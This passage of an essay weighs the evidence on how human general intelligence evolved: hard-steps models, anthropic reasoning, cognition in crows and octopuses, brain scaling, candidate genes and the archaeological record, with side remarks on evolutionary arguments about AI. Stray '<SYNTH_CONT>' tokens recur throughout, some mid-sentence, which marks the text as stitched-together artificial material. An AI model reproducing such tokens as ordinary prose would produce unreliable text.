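The sign test can still be applied, because it requires only knowing which clade in each pair did better. With one pair, the clade that did better has the trait half the time by chance, so the one-tailed probability is 0.5, however large the difference between the clades. Even 0.5 overstates the evidence, since people ask about the human lineage because it did better. If the other branch had evolved general intelligence instead, its members would now be looking for the key innovation among their own traits.

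A bigger difficulty is deciding which trait to test. After the human lineage split from the chimpanzee lineage, language appeared, hands became better at precise grips, people began to cook, childhood lengthened, social learning became more accurate, and brains roughly tripled in size. Biologists call such traits codistributed because they occur in the same lineages, and comparing lineages therefore cannot separate their effects.

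Suppose each of these six traits has a one-in-six chance of having been decisive, and whichever it was had a 90% chance of leading to dominance. After learning that humans did become dominant, the probability for each trait is (1/6 × 0.9) ÷ 0.9, which is still one in six. The answer would be the same with 9% instead of 90%, as long as the figure was equal for all six. If cooking made dominance twice as likely as the other traits did, its probability would rise to 2/7, or about 29%, but the reason for believing that would have to come from evidence other than human dominance itself. There may also have been no single decisive trait. Six traits can form 63 combinations, counting each trait alone, and any of these could have been decisive.

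Comparing humans with other animals can rule out some of the simplest explanations for general intelligence. Elephants have larger brains than humans, orangutans have long childhoods, and chimpanzees learn from one another, so none of these traits is enough by itself, though each could still have been necessary. The comparison cannot rule out traits that only humans have among living animals, such as language and cooking in their human forms.

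The better evidence is about what each trait does and when it appeared. Researchers can teach apes to use symbols, study people who grew up without access to a language, and measure how much energy cooking adds to food. They can also date some of the traits. A trait that appeared long after the change it is supposed to explain cannot have caused it.

### Looking back from the lineage that succeeded

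The physicist Brandon Carter raised a different problem with single cases in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983). He imagines someone who sets a mousetrap to find out whether mice or rats are eating the wheat in a barn. Catching a mouse would not answer the question, because the trap is too small to catch rats.

Only a lineage that has become intelligent can ask how likely that was, so everyone who asks will find that it happened, whether it happens on every planet with life or on one in a trillion. Because of this observation selection effect, the fact that we evolved is no evidence, by itself, that human intelligence was easy to evolve.

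### Carter's hard steps

Carter thought the timing of human evolution was more informative. In 1983, the best estimates were that life had taken about four billion years to produce humans and that the Sun would shine steadily for about ten billion years in total. Evolution has little to do with how fast the Sun burns hydrogen, so it is odd that the two times are so similar.

If intelligence typically took far less time to evolve than a star lasts, we should have appeared much earlier. If it typically took about as long, that would be an unexplained coincidence. Carter preferred the possibility that it typically takes far longer. Intelligence would then evolve on very few planets, and on those it would have to evolve before the star stopped supporting life, usually late in the time available.

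A step is hard if the average wait for it is longer than the available window, *T*. For *n* hard steps, the probability of completing them all by time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. On planets where all *n* steps are completed within the window, the last step comes on average at *nT*/(*n* + 1). The average time left over is *T*/(*n* + 1), which is also the average gap between steps.

| Number of hard steps | Average share of the window gone when intelligence appears |
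|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 6 | 86% |
| 8 | 89% |

Carter therefore estimated in 1983 that there had been only one or two improbable steps. His candidates were the origin of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". Climate models later suggested that the brightening Sun would make Earth too hot in about one billion years, so *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) put Earth's habitable period at about six billion years, five-sixths of which had passed, and raised the estimate to between four and eight steps.

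The timing suggests how many hard steps there were, but not how hard they were. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) borrow an illustration from Hanson in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* Someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In the attempts that succeed, the three hardest locks take about equally long. Even a lock that would normally take a million years takes an average of 0.2 to 0.3 hours in those attempts.

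Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, tried to estimate how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. They considered the origins of life, of cells with nuclei, of sex and of human intelligence. For each, they initially treated every order of magnitude of average waiting time, up to ten billion billion years, as equally likely. This gave an 18% probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence while it remains habitable. After they accounted for observation selection and for when the transitions occurred on Earth, the probability fell to 0.03%.

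The result depends heavily on that starting range, because the dates fit an average wait of a trillion years about as well as one of a billion billion. For Earth's chance to be as likely as not above 10%, the researchers would have had to assume that no step takes more than about four billion years on average. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) describes the same weakness in estimates of how easily life begins. With data from only one planet, the estimate depends mostly on what the researcher assumed beforehand.

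Under the model, if there were six hard steps in 4.5 billion years, and the latest came after the human line split from chimpanzees, the chance that another occurred within the last six million years is about 5 × 6 ÷ 4,500, or 0.7%. Shulman and Bostrom likewise infer that at most one hard step has occurred since the split. This limit is compatible with either a single key innovation or many smaller changes, because it applies only to hard steps, each of which would normally take billions of years. A hundred mutations that each took 50,000 years to arrive and spread would take five million years in total, and none of them would count as hard.

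### An alternative without hard steps

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no hard steps. They offer two explanations other than improbability for why a trait appears to have evolved only once. The first lineage to evolve it may have prevented others from doing so, by occupying the available niche or changing the environment. Or the trait may have evolved several times, and all but one of the lineages died out without leaving recognisable fossils.

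One example is *Paulinella*, a group of amoebas that acquired their own photosynthetic structures around 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants had done so. Biologists know of only three species in this group. If these had lived and died a billion years ago, nobody would know that the event had happened twice.

Mills and colleagues attribute the late arrival of humans to the history of oxygen. Judging by the permanent settlements at the highest altitudes, people need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level, and open fires need about 88%. Oxygen seems to have settled near its present level only 400 to 420 million years ago, so people could not have lived on Earth for roughly the first 91% of its history.

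In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson argues that the major steps are spaced fairly evenly, with a typical gap about as long as the time Earth has left, as the hard-steps model predicts. He grants that each step could have been delayed until conditions were right, but he thinks this spacing would then be a remarkable coincidence.

The oxygen record tells us less about whether the human step was hard than about the total number of hard steps. If Earth became habitable for human-like animals 400 million years ago and will remain so for another billion years, humans appeared 29% of the way through that window. By Carter's formula, the probability of humans appearing that early is 0.29 with one hard step inside the window, 0.08 with two and 0.02 with three. Several hard steps in that time are unlikely, but the dates are quite compatible with one or none. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have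 refuted Carter's model.

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, argue for two especially hard steps, the genetic code and symbolic language, which are close to Carter's original pair. A code is useless without something to read it, and genes also specify the molecules that read genes, so code and reader had to become useful together. The researchers argue that language presented the same difficulty. They offer this as a conjecture. It gives a reason why the last step might be hard, but no estimate of how long that step should take. A crude code with a crude reader might also have worked well enough to improve gradually.

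### What this does to evolutionary arguments about AI

Several philosophers and engineers have argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, human engineers can probably do so before long. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this assumes intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve. They compare a world where small improvements lead to human-level intelligence on most planets that have life with one where it appears on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In either world, every civilisation would find that intelligence had evolved on its own planet.

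In one version of the argument, engineers would rerun evolution on computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of animal neurons within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, not counting any reduction from more efficient methods. If Earth was lucky to produce general intelligence, engineers might also need to simulate a vast number of planets where it never evolved.

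What we can learn from our own existence depends on an unresolved dispute about probability. Suppose that a coin toss decides whether ten people or a thousand will exist, and you are one of them. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of whichever group exists, so you learn nothing about the coin from the fact that you exist. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that you should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, which makes it a hundred times as likely that a thousand people exist as that ten do.

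Someone who accepts the Self-Indication Assumption will be almost certain that intelligence is not extraordinarily hard to evolve, because more observers would exist if it were easy. But the assumption also implies that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us should be certain that we live in one, even without astronomical evidence. Shulman and Bostrom, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, treat such implications as a reason for caution.

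Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, only facts that observers would not inevitably find are useful evidence. Observers will always find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but they might not have found that complex cognition also evolved in crows and octopuses, so those animals are evidence about how easily complex cognition evolves.

### Crows, parrots and octopuses

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses now have good memories, communicate by changing their appearance, and use tools. Some carry coconut shell halves to shelter in. *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task* (Schnell et al., 2021) found that cuttlefish would ignore an ordinary piece of food and wait for a better one, sometimes for about two minutes.

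The ancestors of crows and humans separated about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves, and some deceive rivals to protect hidden food. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes Alex, an African grey parrot that could count and identify objects.

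Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolution could get from a simple nervous system to complex learning, memory and tool use without extraordinary luck. They add that the lineages in which these abilities evolved are not fully independent cases. Eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins and some controlling genes inherited from a common ancestor. Similarly, the common ancestor of crows, octopuses and humans already had neurons, and may have had some less visible feature that made later brains possible.

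### Whether the same architecture evolved twice

Mammals do much of their complex processing in the six-layered neocortex. Birds lack these layers and rely on clusters of neurons elsewhere in the pallium, the part of the vertebrate brain from which the neocortex also develops. Biologists have disagreed for decades about whether these circuits share an origin. According to Quanta Magazine, the neuroscientist Harvey Karten thought that birds and mammals had inherited the same circuits. But another neuroscientist, Luis Puelles, compared embryos, found that the structures grow from different areas of the pallium, and concluded that they evolved independently.

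Three studies published together in *Science* in February 2025 used newer methods. In one, Rueda-Alaña and colleagues (2025) compared chicks, geckos and mice, and found that neurons with corresponding functions in sensory circuits form at different times and in different brain regions across the three species. They take this as evidence that the circuits evolved their similarities independently.

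Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, catalogued the cells of the chicken pallium by the genes they express. According to the University of the Basque Country's summary, *Birds have developed complex brains independently from mammals*, birds have kept most of the inhibitory neurons found in other vertebrates, but their excitatory neurons, which carry information through the pallium, evolved differently. But neurons in one region of the bird pallium resemble those in the deep layers of the mammalian neocortex. Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues found the same resemblance in the third study, which compared the DNA switches that control genes.

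Birds and mammals seem to have evolved similar circuits separately, partly from cell types inherited from their common ancestor. All three studies used chickens, so their findings apply to birds in general and cannot show what changed in crows and parrots.

The number of neurons did change. In *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016), Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues counted cells in 28 bird species. A blue-and-yellow macaw has about 1.9 billion neurons in its pallium, slightly more than a rhesus monkey has in its cortex, although the macaw's brain weighs less than a quarter as much. Both lineages have many densely packed neurons, but the layouts are very different. The octopus layout differs even more, with most of the animal's roughly 500 million neurons in its arms.

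These cases weigh against any claim that complex cognition needs six layers. They are weaker evidence against Byrnes's idea of a core learning algorithm, because birds might run much the same algorithm in a different arrangement of cells. The studies compare cell types and development, not what the circuits compute.

### Whether larger brains produce more species

Brain size has changed many times, so researchers can test its effects by comparing lineages, which they cannot do for human intelligence. *Larger brains spur species diversification in birds* (Sayol, Lapiedra and colleagues, 2019) combined brain measurements for more than 1,900 species with two methods of estimating diversification rates. Under both methods, lineages with larger relative brain size (brain mass compared with what body mass predicts) had diversified faster. The effect seemed to come from more speciation rather than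 less extinction.

The sample is large, but it covers under a fifth of living birds, and close relatives inherited much of their brain size from the same ancestors. Parrots and songbirds also learn their calls or songs, which could itself help populations split. The result carries the usual risk of being a false positive, and without fossils, the separate estimates of speciation and extinction are especially doubtful. Two methods agree, which supports the result, but both used the same species and the same evolutionary history.

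Results from other groups are mixed. Melchionna and colleagues (2020), in *Macroevolutionary trends of brain mass in Primates*, used a tree of 317 living and extinct species and found that relative brain size and speciation rates both began to rise in the same geological epoch. Because both trends occurred in one group, this is only one case of the two rising together, however many species share them. Abelson (2016), in *Brain size is correlated with endangerment status in mammals*, found that mammals with larger relative brain size are at greater risk of extinction today, particularly if their bodies are small.

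Among cephalopods, octopuses, squid and cuttlefish together number about 800 species, while their small-brained sister clade, the nautiluses, has fewer than ten. This is only one comparison, and the larger clade also lost its external shell, which could explain the difference in species numbers.

Even if larger brains do produce more species, that would not explain human dominance, which came without any surviving burst of species.

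### The last step to human generality

Shulman gives three interpretations of the abilities of octopuses, crows and elephants. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, or it may require a hard step that none of these animals has taken. The third possibility is that their common ancestor had an unusually extensible nervous system, which observers would always find in their own past. Shulman and Bostrom add that an animal's abilities may come from a design that cannot develop much further, just as a chess program's skill does not carry over to other tasks.

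No other lineage is known to have reached human-level intelligence, so there is no second case to help decide between these interpretations. Humans may have prevented other lineages from reaching it by taking over the niche and driving competitors extinct, but that cannot explain why none did so before humans existed.

As a rough calculation, suppose that five lineages had crow-like abilities for 20 million years each before humans appeared, and none went further. If such a lineage needed five million years on average to reach human-level intelligence, the chance that all five would fail is e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion. With an average of 50 million years it is 14%, and with a trillion years it is almost 100%. The failures are therefore evidence against a quick and reliable last step. They don't rule out an extremely improbable one, and neither does our own success, because any observers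 would find a success in their own lineage however improbable the step was.

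## Whether the human lineage shows a sudden change

The last step to human intelligence happened only once, but it left evidence in fossil skulls, genes and artefacts. People who think it was a sudden change in design often start with the skulls.

### Sutskever's chart

At the machine learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever predicted that pre-training, in which a network learns by predicting the next word in vast amounts of text, would end because "we have but one internet". Later he showed a chart of brain mass against body mass. Mammals in general lay along a straight line, while humans and their extinct relatives lay along a steeper one. According to the transcript in *Pre-Training-Is-Dead?*, he called this a precedent, an example of biology finding "some kind of different scaling".

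Maginative's *Ilya Sutskever Signals the End of Current AI Training Methods* reports that Sutskever drew the lesson that AI might also need a new way of scaling. The forum post *An observation on self-play* points out that he had shown a similar picture in 2017, explaining that once the main threat to our ancestors came from other humans, slightly more intelligence always helped an individual to rise in the tribe. The counterpart in AI would be self-play, in which systems improve by competing with one another.

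Sutskever's chart is weaker evidence than it looks. Neither axis measures ability, whereas a scaling law in AI relates a network's errors to the computation and data used to train it. The hominins (humans and the extinct species on our side of the split from chimpanzees) also lived at different times. Later species tended to have larger brains, and many had larger bodies too. The steep line may therefore reflect selection for bigger brains over time, without any new relationship between brain size and body size.

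### One curve or thirty lines

The best support for a separate hominin line comes from Smaers, Rothman and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of mammalian brain size*. They used 1,311 living and 107 extinct species, and found that mammals fall along 30 different lines. Of the 29 shifts from one line to another, 16 changed the slope. On a chart with logarithmic axes, a slope of *b* means that brain mass rises with body mass to the power *b*, so each slope implies how much larger the brain should be in a species with twice the body mass:

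| Group | Slope | Brain mass when body mass doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestral mammals | 0.51 | × 1.42 |
| Colobine monkeys | 0.67 | × 1.59 |
| Baboons, macaques and relatives | 0.43 | × 1.35 |
| Great apes | 0.23 | × 1.17 |
| Hominins | 1.10 | × 2.14 |

The slope of brain size against body size increases more from great apes to hominins than in any other change in the study. But seals and their relatives have the same slope as great apes, so slope is not a reliable guide to intelligence. The slope depends on how much brain and body size vary within a group. Brain size varies 6.45 times as much among hominins as among great apes, while body size varies only 1.58 times as much.

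The hominin line is also based on few data points. In *Brain-body allometry revisited across mammals* (2021), John Hawks reports that the data include only species averages for a handful of hominins. He thinks adding more species, and the variation within each, would probably change the pattern.

Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, argue that the relationship between brain size and body mass is curved, even on logarithmic axes. In their data on 1,504 species, brain size changes about 44% less for a given change in body mass in the largest mammals than in the smallest. One curve for all mammals fitted far better than a separate straight line for each order (a major group, such as primates or rodents). A straight line drawn through a group of large animals will be shallow simply because it covers the flatter part of the curve.

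The two studies disagree mainly because they allow for irregular evolution in different ways. Smaers and colleagues relate brain size to body size with straight lines, and a new line can begin at many points in the tree. Venditti and colleagues fit a single curve but let brain size move away from it faster on some branches than on others. When brain size increases quickly in a lineage, the Smaers method tends to fit a new line, while the Venditti method tends to assign that branch a faster rate of change.

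The curve might explain the shallow slope for great apes, which are large animals. It can't explain the hominin slope, which is the steepest of all, because it predicts a shallow slope for animals of our size. Humans are therefore unusual in both studies, but researchers still disagree about whether hominins followed a new rule or quickly departed from an old one.

On the branch leading to humans, relative brain size evolved at 23 times the background rate for mammals. In this model, the rate measures how much variance builds up over time, so the typical change is √23, or about 4.8, times as large as usual. The branch leading to Temminck's mouse, a small African rodent, has a similarly extreme rate, about 21 times the background, but no one has claimed that the mouse made a breakthrough in intelligence.

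Primate brains had also been growing relative to bodies for more than 55 million years. Brain mass increased on over 80% of primate branches, while body mass increased on under 65%. Only rodents and carnivores show a similar trend, and theirs is weaker. Human brain growth looks like the fastest part of a very old trend, which suits the view that our brains are scaled-up primate brains. But the figure of 23 is an average over the whole time since our lineage split from the chimpanzees', so researchers need fossils to find out whether the growth came in a burst.

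### How hominin brains grew

Brain size changed very little during the first few million years of the human lineage. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* compiled 193 fossils, and until roughly two million years ago their braincases held about 500 millilitres or less, only slightly more than a great ape's. Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, likewise finds that australopithecines fit the pattern of other primates, and that brains began to grow steeply when *Homo* appeared about 2.5 million years ago.

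Biologists have long argued about whether the later growth in brain size came in jumps. According to the theory of punctuated equilibrium, species change little once they exist, and most change happens in brief episodes when new species form. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) tested this with 285 skulls. They split each skull's age into two numbers: the average age of its species, and how much older or younger the skull was than that average. If brains had grown only in jumps between species, the second number should not predict brain size.

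The result was the reverse. Later skulls within a species had larger braincases. The average age of the species made no significant difference once the team accounted for body mass, and neither did the number of times the lineage had split. Braincase size increased faster in later species, and fastest in Neanderthals. This held when the team changed how they divided the fossils into species.

One weakness is that 184 of the skulls had no body mass estimate of their own, so Püschel and colleagues gave each a random value from the range for its species, which hides any link between brain size and body size within a species. Some of the increase in brain size they attribute to time could therefore be due to bodies getting larger, though the link is also weak in living people and monkeys.

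Brain growth within species may not have been steady. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, treated the skulls as one series and found two periods of growth, from 2.0 to 1.5 million years ago and from 0.7 million to 10,000 years ago. Brain size changed little between these periods or in the million years before the first. This is compatible with the result from Püschel and colleagues, who fitted a single trend to each species and so would have averaged over a pause.

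Even during the periods of growth, brain size increased much more slowly than selection can achieve. Gingerich estimates that it typically changed by 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, about the same as traits in modern field studies. Brain volume roughly doubled within *Homo* over two million years, or about 80,000 generations. If the standard deviation was around 10% of the average, doubling takes about seven standard deviations, which is less than 0.0001 standard deviations per generation, so the changes between generations must nearly all have cancelled out. This growth doesn't require an exceptional mutation, and its slow pace fits Yudkowsky's point that evolution could have enlarged the brain much faster if size alone had been worth having.

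Hubbe and Harvati (2026) go further and doubt that there was steady selection for larger brains at all. In *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, they measured the shape and size of 63 fossil and 24 recent skulls, then compared six models of how they had changed. For the main change in braincase shape on the way to modern humans, a random walk received 96% of the support and gradual directional selection less than 4%. In the best model for braincase size, size fluctuated around a stable average.

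This is hard to accept as it stands, because the braincase did get much larger. Hubbe and Harvati had only eight groups of skulls, and fewer in each lineage. Their scoring method penalises extra parameters, and the directional selection model has one more than the random walk model. They acknowledge that without the penalty, directional selection would fit the main trends better, and that they have too few groups to test properly for jumps. When they left out the earliest fossils or merged the Neanderthals into one group, models with a jump or a move towards a new optimum fit the Neanderthal lineage better.

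Other studies of the same fossils describe either a gradual trend interrupted by steps or an acceleration. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* finds that accelerating growth with a consistent direction fits best, but acceleration without a consistent direction fits almost as well, and the difference of 1.45 AICc points means little. The fossils support growth over about two million years, probably with at least one long pause, rather than a single leap.

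### Whether the front of the brain grew more than expected

A change in the brain's design might appear in its proportions, and the obvious place to look is the prefrontal cortex. In the early twentieth century, the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann estimated that it covers 29% of the cortex in humans, 17% in chimpanzees and 11.5% in rhesus monkeys. The prefrontal share rises with brain size among primates in general, so these figures alone don't show that humans are special. *Comparing Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Across Species* explains that the dispute is over whether the human share is larger than this trend predicts.

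A rough test is to extend the trend from monkeys to chimpanzees. A chimpanzee's brain is 4.8 times as heavy as a rhesus monkey's, and on Brodmann's figures the prefrontal share is 1.48 times as large. A human brain is another 3.25 times as heavy, so by the same rule the share should rise by a factor of 1.34. *The prefrontal cortex* also gives newer estimates, and these can go through the same calculation:

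| Measure of the prefrontal share | Human share relative to chimpanzee, predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Surface area (Brodmann) | 1.34 | 1.71 |
| Grey matter (newer) | 1.41 | 1.2 |
| White matter (newer) | 1.29 | 1.7 |

Grey matter contains the cell bodies of neurons, and white matter consists of the fibres that connect them. Humans are above the trend on Brodmann's measure and for white matter, but below it for grey matter. Two species are too few to establish a trend, but larger comparisons also give different results for grey and white matter. *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many* cites studies in which humans have as much frontal grey matter as expected for a large primate, but more prefrontal white matter.

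Results also depend on where researchers draw the boundary of the prefrontal cortex. *The prefrontal cortex* reports that this region contains 8% of cortical neurons, while the figures in *The uniqueness of the human brain* imply 29%, partly because they include neighbouring areas that help to plan movements. According to *A Brain for Speech*, the prefrontal cortex expanded together with other association areas, which combine information from several senses, while areas that handle basic sensation and movement changed less.

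There is little sign that the human frontal cortex is oversized, but the human brain may have extra wiring. In 2008 James Rilling and colleagues used brain scans to trace the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that connects language areas. In humans it reached far into the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain. This extension was much smaller in chimpanzees and seemed to be absent in macaques.

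Fossils preserve a little of this history, because the brain leaves faint impressions on the inside of the skull. In *The primitive brain of early Homo* (2021), Marcia Ponce de León and colleagues examined skulls about 1.8 million years old from Dmanisi in Georgia and concluded that the frontal lobes were still arranged like an ape's. A more modern arrangement appeared between about 1.7 and 1.5 million years ago. In *The evolution of modern human brain shape* (2018), Simon Neubauer and colleagues found that brains had reached their present size by 300,000 years ago, but became rounder until some time between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Brains therefore changed in more than size at least twice. The later change was gradual, and nobody knows whether it affected how people thought.

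### FOXP2, the "language gene"

Geneticists once seemed to have found a decisive change in a gene called FOXP2. About half the members of a London family, the KE family, had severe difficulty coordinating the movements of speech, and many also struggled with grammar. In 2001 researchers traced the disorder to a mutation in FOXP2. The next year, Wolfgang Enard and colleagues reported that the human FOXP2 protein differs from the chimpanzee version at only two positions. They also found signs that natural selection had spread a variant of the gene through the human population within the last 200,000 years. Newspapers began to write about a "language gene".

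The recent date soon looked doubtful, because Neanderthals turned out to have both changes. Enard's team had used 20 people, few of them African. Populations grew rapidly after leaving Africa, and rapid growth produces many rare variants, as does a selective sweep (the rapid spread of a favourable mutation). When Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues repeated the test with many more genomes from a more varied sample, in *No Evidence for Recent Selection at FOXP2 among Diverse Human Populations* (2018), the evidence for a recent sweep disappeared.

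People need a working copy of FOXP2 to speak normally, and mice with the two human changes to the gene learn differently and have altered connections in the basal ganglia. But speech can depend on a gene that did not make it possible in the first place. The evidence supports the weaker claim that FOXP2 is one of many genes involved in speech, and that its two changes are older than our species.

### Genes that make more neurons

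Two other candidates have larger effects on the brain. Both are partial copies of older genes, and chimpanzees have no working version of either.

The gene ARHGAP11B arose around five million years ago. It makes certain cells in the developing cortex divide more often before they turn into neurons. In 2015 Marta Florio and colleagues switched it on in mouse embryos, and the normally smooth cortex sometimes folded. In 2020 Michael Heide and colleagues put it into marmosets, which are small monkeys, and the fetuses developed a larger and more folded cortex. The gene's effect depends on a change to a single letter of its DNA, so one mutation can greatly change how a brain develops.

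NOTCH2NL is a small family of genes that delay when dividing cells become neurons, which gives the cells time to multiply. Two teams described it in 2018, and one of them, David Haussler's group, estimated that a broken copy became functional three to four million years ago, shortly before our ancestors' brains began to get bigger. People who lack the stretch of chromosome that contains these genes often have small heads, and people with an extra copy of it often have large ones, though other genes in that stretch could be partly responsible.

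Each round of division doubles the number of cells, and the human cortex has about two and a half times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, so about 1.3 extra rounds would be enough. This evidence supports the idea that a few mutations had large effects. But the main effect in these experiments is more neurons, which is a change of scale, and none of them shows a new way of processing information.

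Researchers have also looked for genetic changes that separate modern humans from Neanderthals. In 2014 Kay Prüfer and colleagues counted only 96 places in the body's proteins where practically all living people differ from the Neanderthal and Denisovan genomes (Denisovans were close relatives of Neanderthals in Asia). One is in the protein TKTL1. In 2022 Anneline Pinson and colleagues found that the modern version led to more of the cells that make cortical neurons, but critics replied that some living people have the older version. Another is in the protein NOVA1. In 2025 Robert Darnell's group reported that mice with the modern version made different calls. These are real effects on brains and behaviour, but a change in mouse calls doesn't show that the modern version of NOVA1 helped produce grammar in humans.

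### Testing for a single recent mutation

If all living people had inherited a mutation from one individual 50,000 years ago, everyone's DNA at that spot in the genome would descend from a single copy of that age. David Reich describes his group's search for such spots in *Who We Are and How We Got Here* (2018). Outside the Y chromosome and mitochondrial DNA, they found no spot where everyone shared an ancestor less than about 320,000 years ago.

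This is strong evidence against the mutation Klein proposed, and it also counts against a mutation within the period Berwick and Chomsky allow for Merge. It is not quite conclusive, because the search skipped repetitive parts of the genome that are hard to read, where copied genes such as NOTCH2NL tend to lie. It also provides no evidence against a mutation older than 320,000 years, or against selection that made many existing variants slightly more common.

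In *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* (2020), Bart de Boer, Bill Thompson and colleagues asked whether one mutation with a huge advantage is a more likely route to language than several with smaller ones. A more useful mutation is more likely to spread once it exists, but much less likely to arise. To weigh these two effects, the researchers combined a standard model of how mutations spread, in a population of no more than about 15,000, with a theory of how often mutations with benefits of different sizes arise.

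A simplified version shows the trade-off. Suppose that useful mutations give an average advantage of 2%, and that larger advantages become exponentially rarer:

| | One mutation worth 20% | Ten mutations worth 2% each |
|---|---|---|
| Share of useful mutations at least this good | 1 in 22,000 | 37% |
| Chance that one spreads (about 2*s*) | 40% | 4% |
| Useful mutations needed, on average | 55,000 | 680 |
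| Time to spread, one after another | 96 generations | 9,600 generations |

The route with ten mutations needs about 80 times fewer lucky events. De Boer and colleagues conclude that the most likely history is a moderate number of mutations with moderate effects.

A defender could cite the last row in reply. At 25 years per generation, ten steps in strict sequence would take 240,000 years, longer than the roughly 140,000 that Berwick and Chomsky allow. Their theory therefore depends heavily on the late starting date. If language began evolving half a million years ago, or if some of the steps overlapped, there was plenty of time. The calculation also favours their theory by assuming that the mutation helped its first carrier as much as later ones. An ability useful only in conversation would have been of very little use to the first person who had it.

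The result concerns what is likely in general, so a single mutation is still possible, though unlikely. But population genetics doesn't support Berwick and Chomsky's claim that there was one, so their evidence would have to come from linguistics.

### The revolution 50,000 years ago

Klein based his case on artefacts, and archaeologists have disputed it for a quarter of a century. In *The revolution that wasn't* (2000), Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued that the sudden change was largely an illusion created by studying Europe. Modern humans arrived there with their skills already developed, so the European record shows an abrupt replacement. In Africa, the supposedly new behaviours appear one by one over a very long period, which McBrearty and Brooks saw as a gradual build-up across the continent. People there were making blades and grinding pigment more than 250,000 years ago, and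 barbed bone points from Katanda in central Africa are about 90,000 years old.

Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will (2023) reviewed the evidence again in *The revolution that still isn't* and found that even this account was too simple. Innovations appeared at different times in different regions, lasted for different periods and sometimes disappeared. In southern Africa, for instance, finely worked stone points and small blades set into handles both appeared and disappeared before 50,000 years ago. Scerri and Will found no date at which the full set of modern behaviours appeared together, and no direct link to a change in the brain. They think people had similar mental abilities throughout, and expressed them differently depending on population size and contact between populations.

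The most informative part of this record is the disappearance and later return of some techniques. A group can lose a technique when it shrinks or becomes isolated, but a mutation that has spread through a whole population does not vanish for ten thousand years and then return. This is the pattern one would expect if knowledge was the limiting factor.

Klein is right, though, that art and ornaments are much more common after 50,000 years ago and persist from then on. Larger populations could also explain this. In 2009 Adam Powell and colleagues estimated from genetic data that Europe 45,000 years ago had about the same population density as parts of Africa 100,000 years ago, when signs of modern behaviour first appeared there. Estimates of ancient populations are rough, so this shows only that a mutation isn't necessary to explain the change.

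The history of human populations is also evidence against a late mutation. In 2025 Shigeru Miyagawa and colleagues reviewed 15 genetic studies and estimated that the first major division among our ancestors occurred about 135,000 years ago. Every living population has full language, so the capacity for it was presumably in place by then. A later mutation could have spread between the separated groups by interbreeding, but it would have had to reach all of them.

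Older tools show no single turning point either. *Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben‐Dor and Barkai, 2026) compares several measures over the last two million years or more. The length of cutting edge that toolmakers got from a given weight of stone rose until the time of the Neanderthals, then levelled off. The number of steps needed to make a tool barely changed until about 600,000 years ago, then increased. The greatest distance people carried stone grew about a hundredfold. Ben‐Dor and Barkai use these trends to support their own theory, that the decline of large prey drove them all, but most of the measurements come from other researchers.

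### Fast changes, single changes and hidden ones

Brains did grow unusually fast in our lineage, as Sutskever's chart shows, but many small genetic changes can add up to a fast change. If 1,100 genetic variants each made the brain 0.1% larger, together they would triple its size (1.001¹¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3). Selection can make all of them more common at the same time, as probably happened in the guppies bred for larger brains.

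Conversely, a single change can have slow effects. If one mutation had made people better at learning from each other, their knowledge might still have taken thousands of generations to accumulate, and the artefacts would show a gradual build-up. Nearly everything in the archaeological record is therefore compatible with one decisive change, as long as that change did not come late.

That defence is weaker when one change has to explain everything. NOTCH2NL became active more than three million years ago, brains started growing a million years or so later, the frontal lobes took on a modern arrangement after that, and toolmaking became more elaborate only about 600,000 years ago. Brains have become smaller since the end of the last ice age, while technology has advanced faster than ever. A single cause would need a different delay for each of these, and each delay would need its own explanation,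 as with the jaws of wrasses. Several changes, each building on earlier ones, are a simpler explanation.

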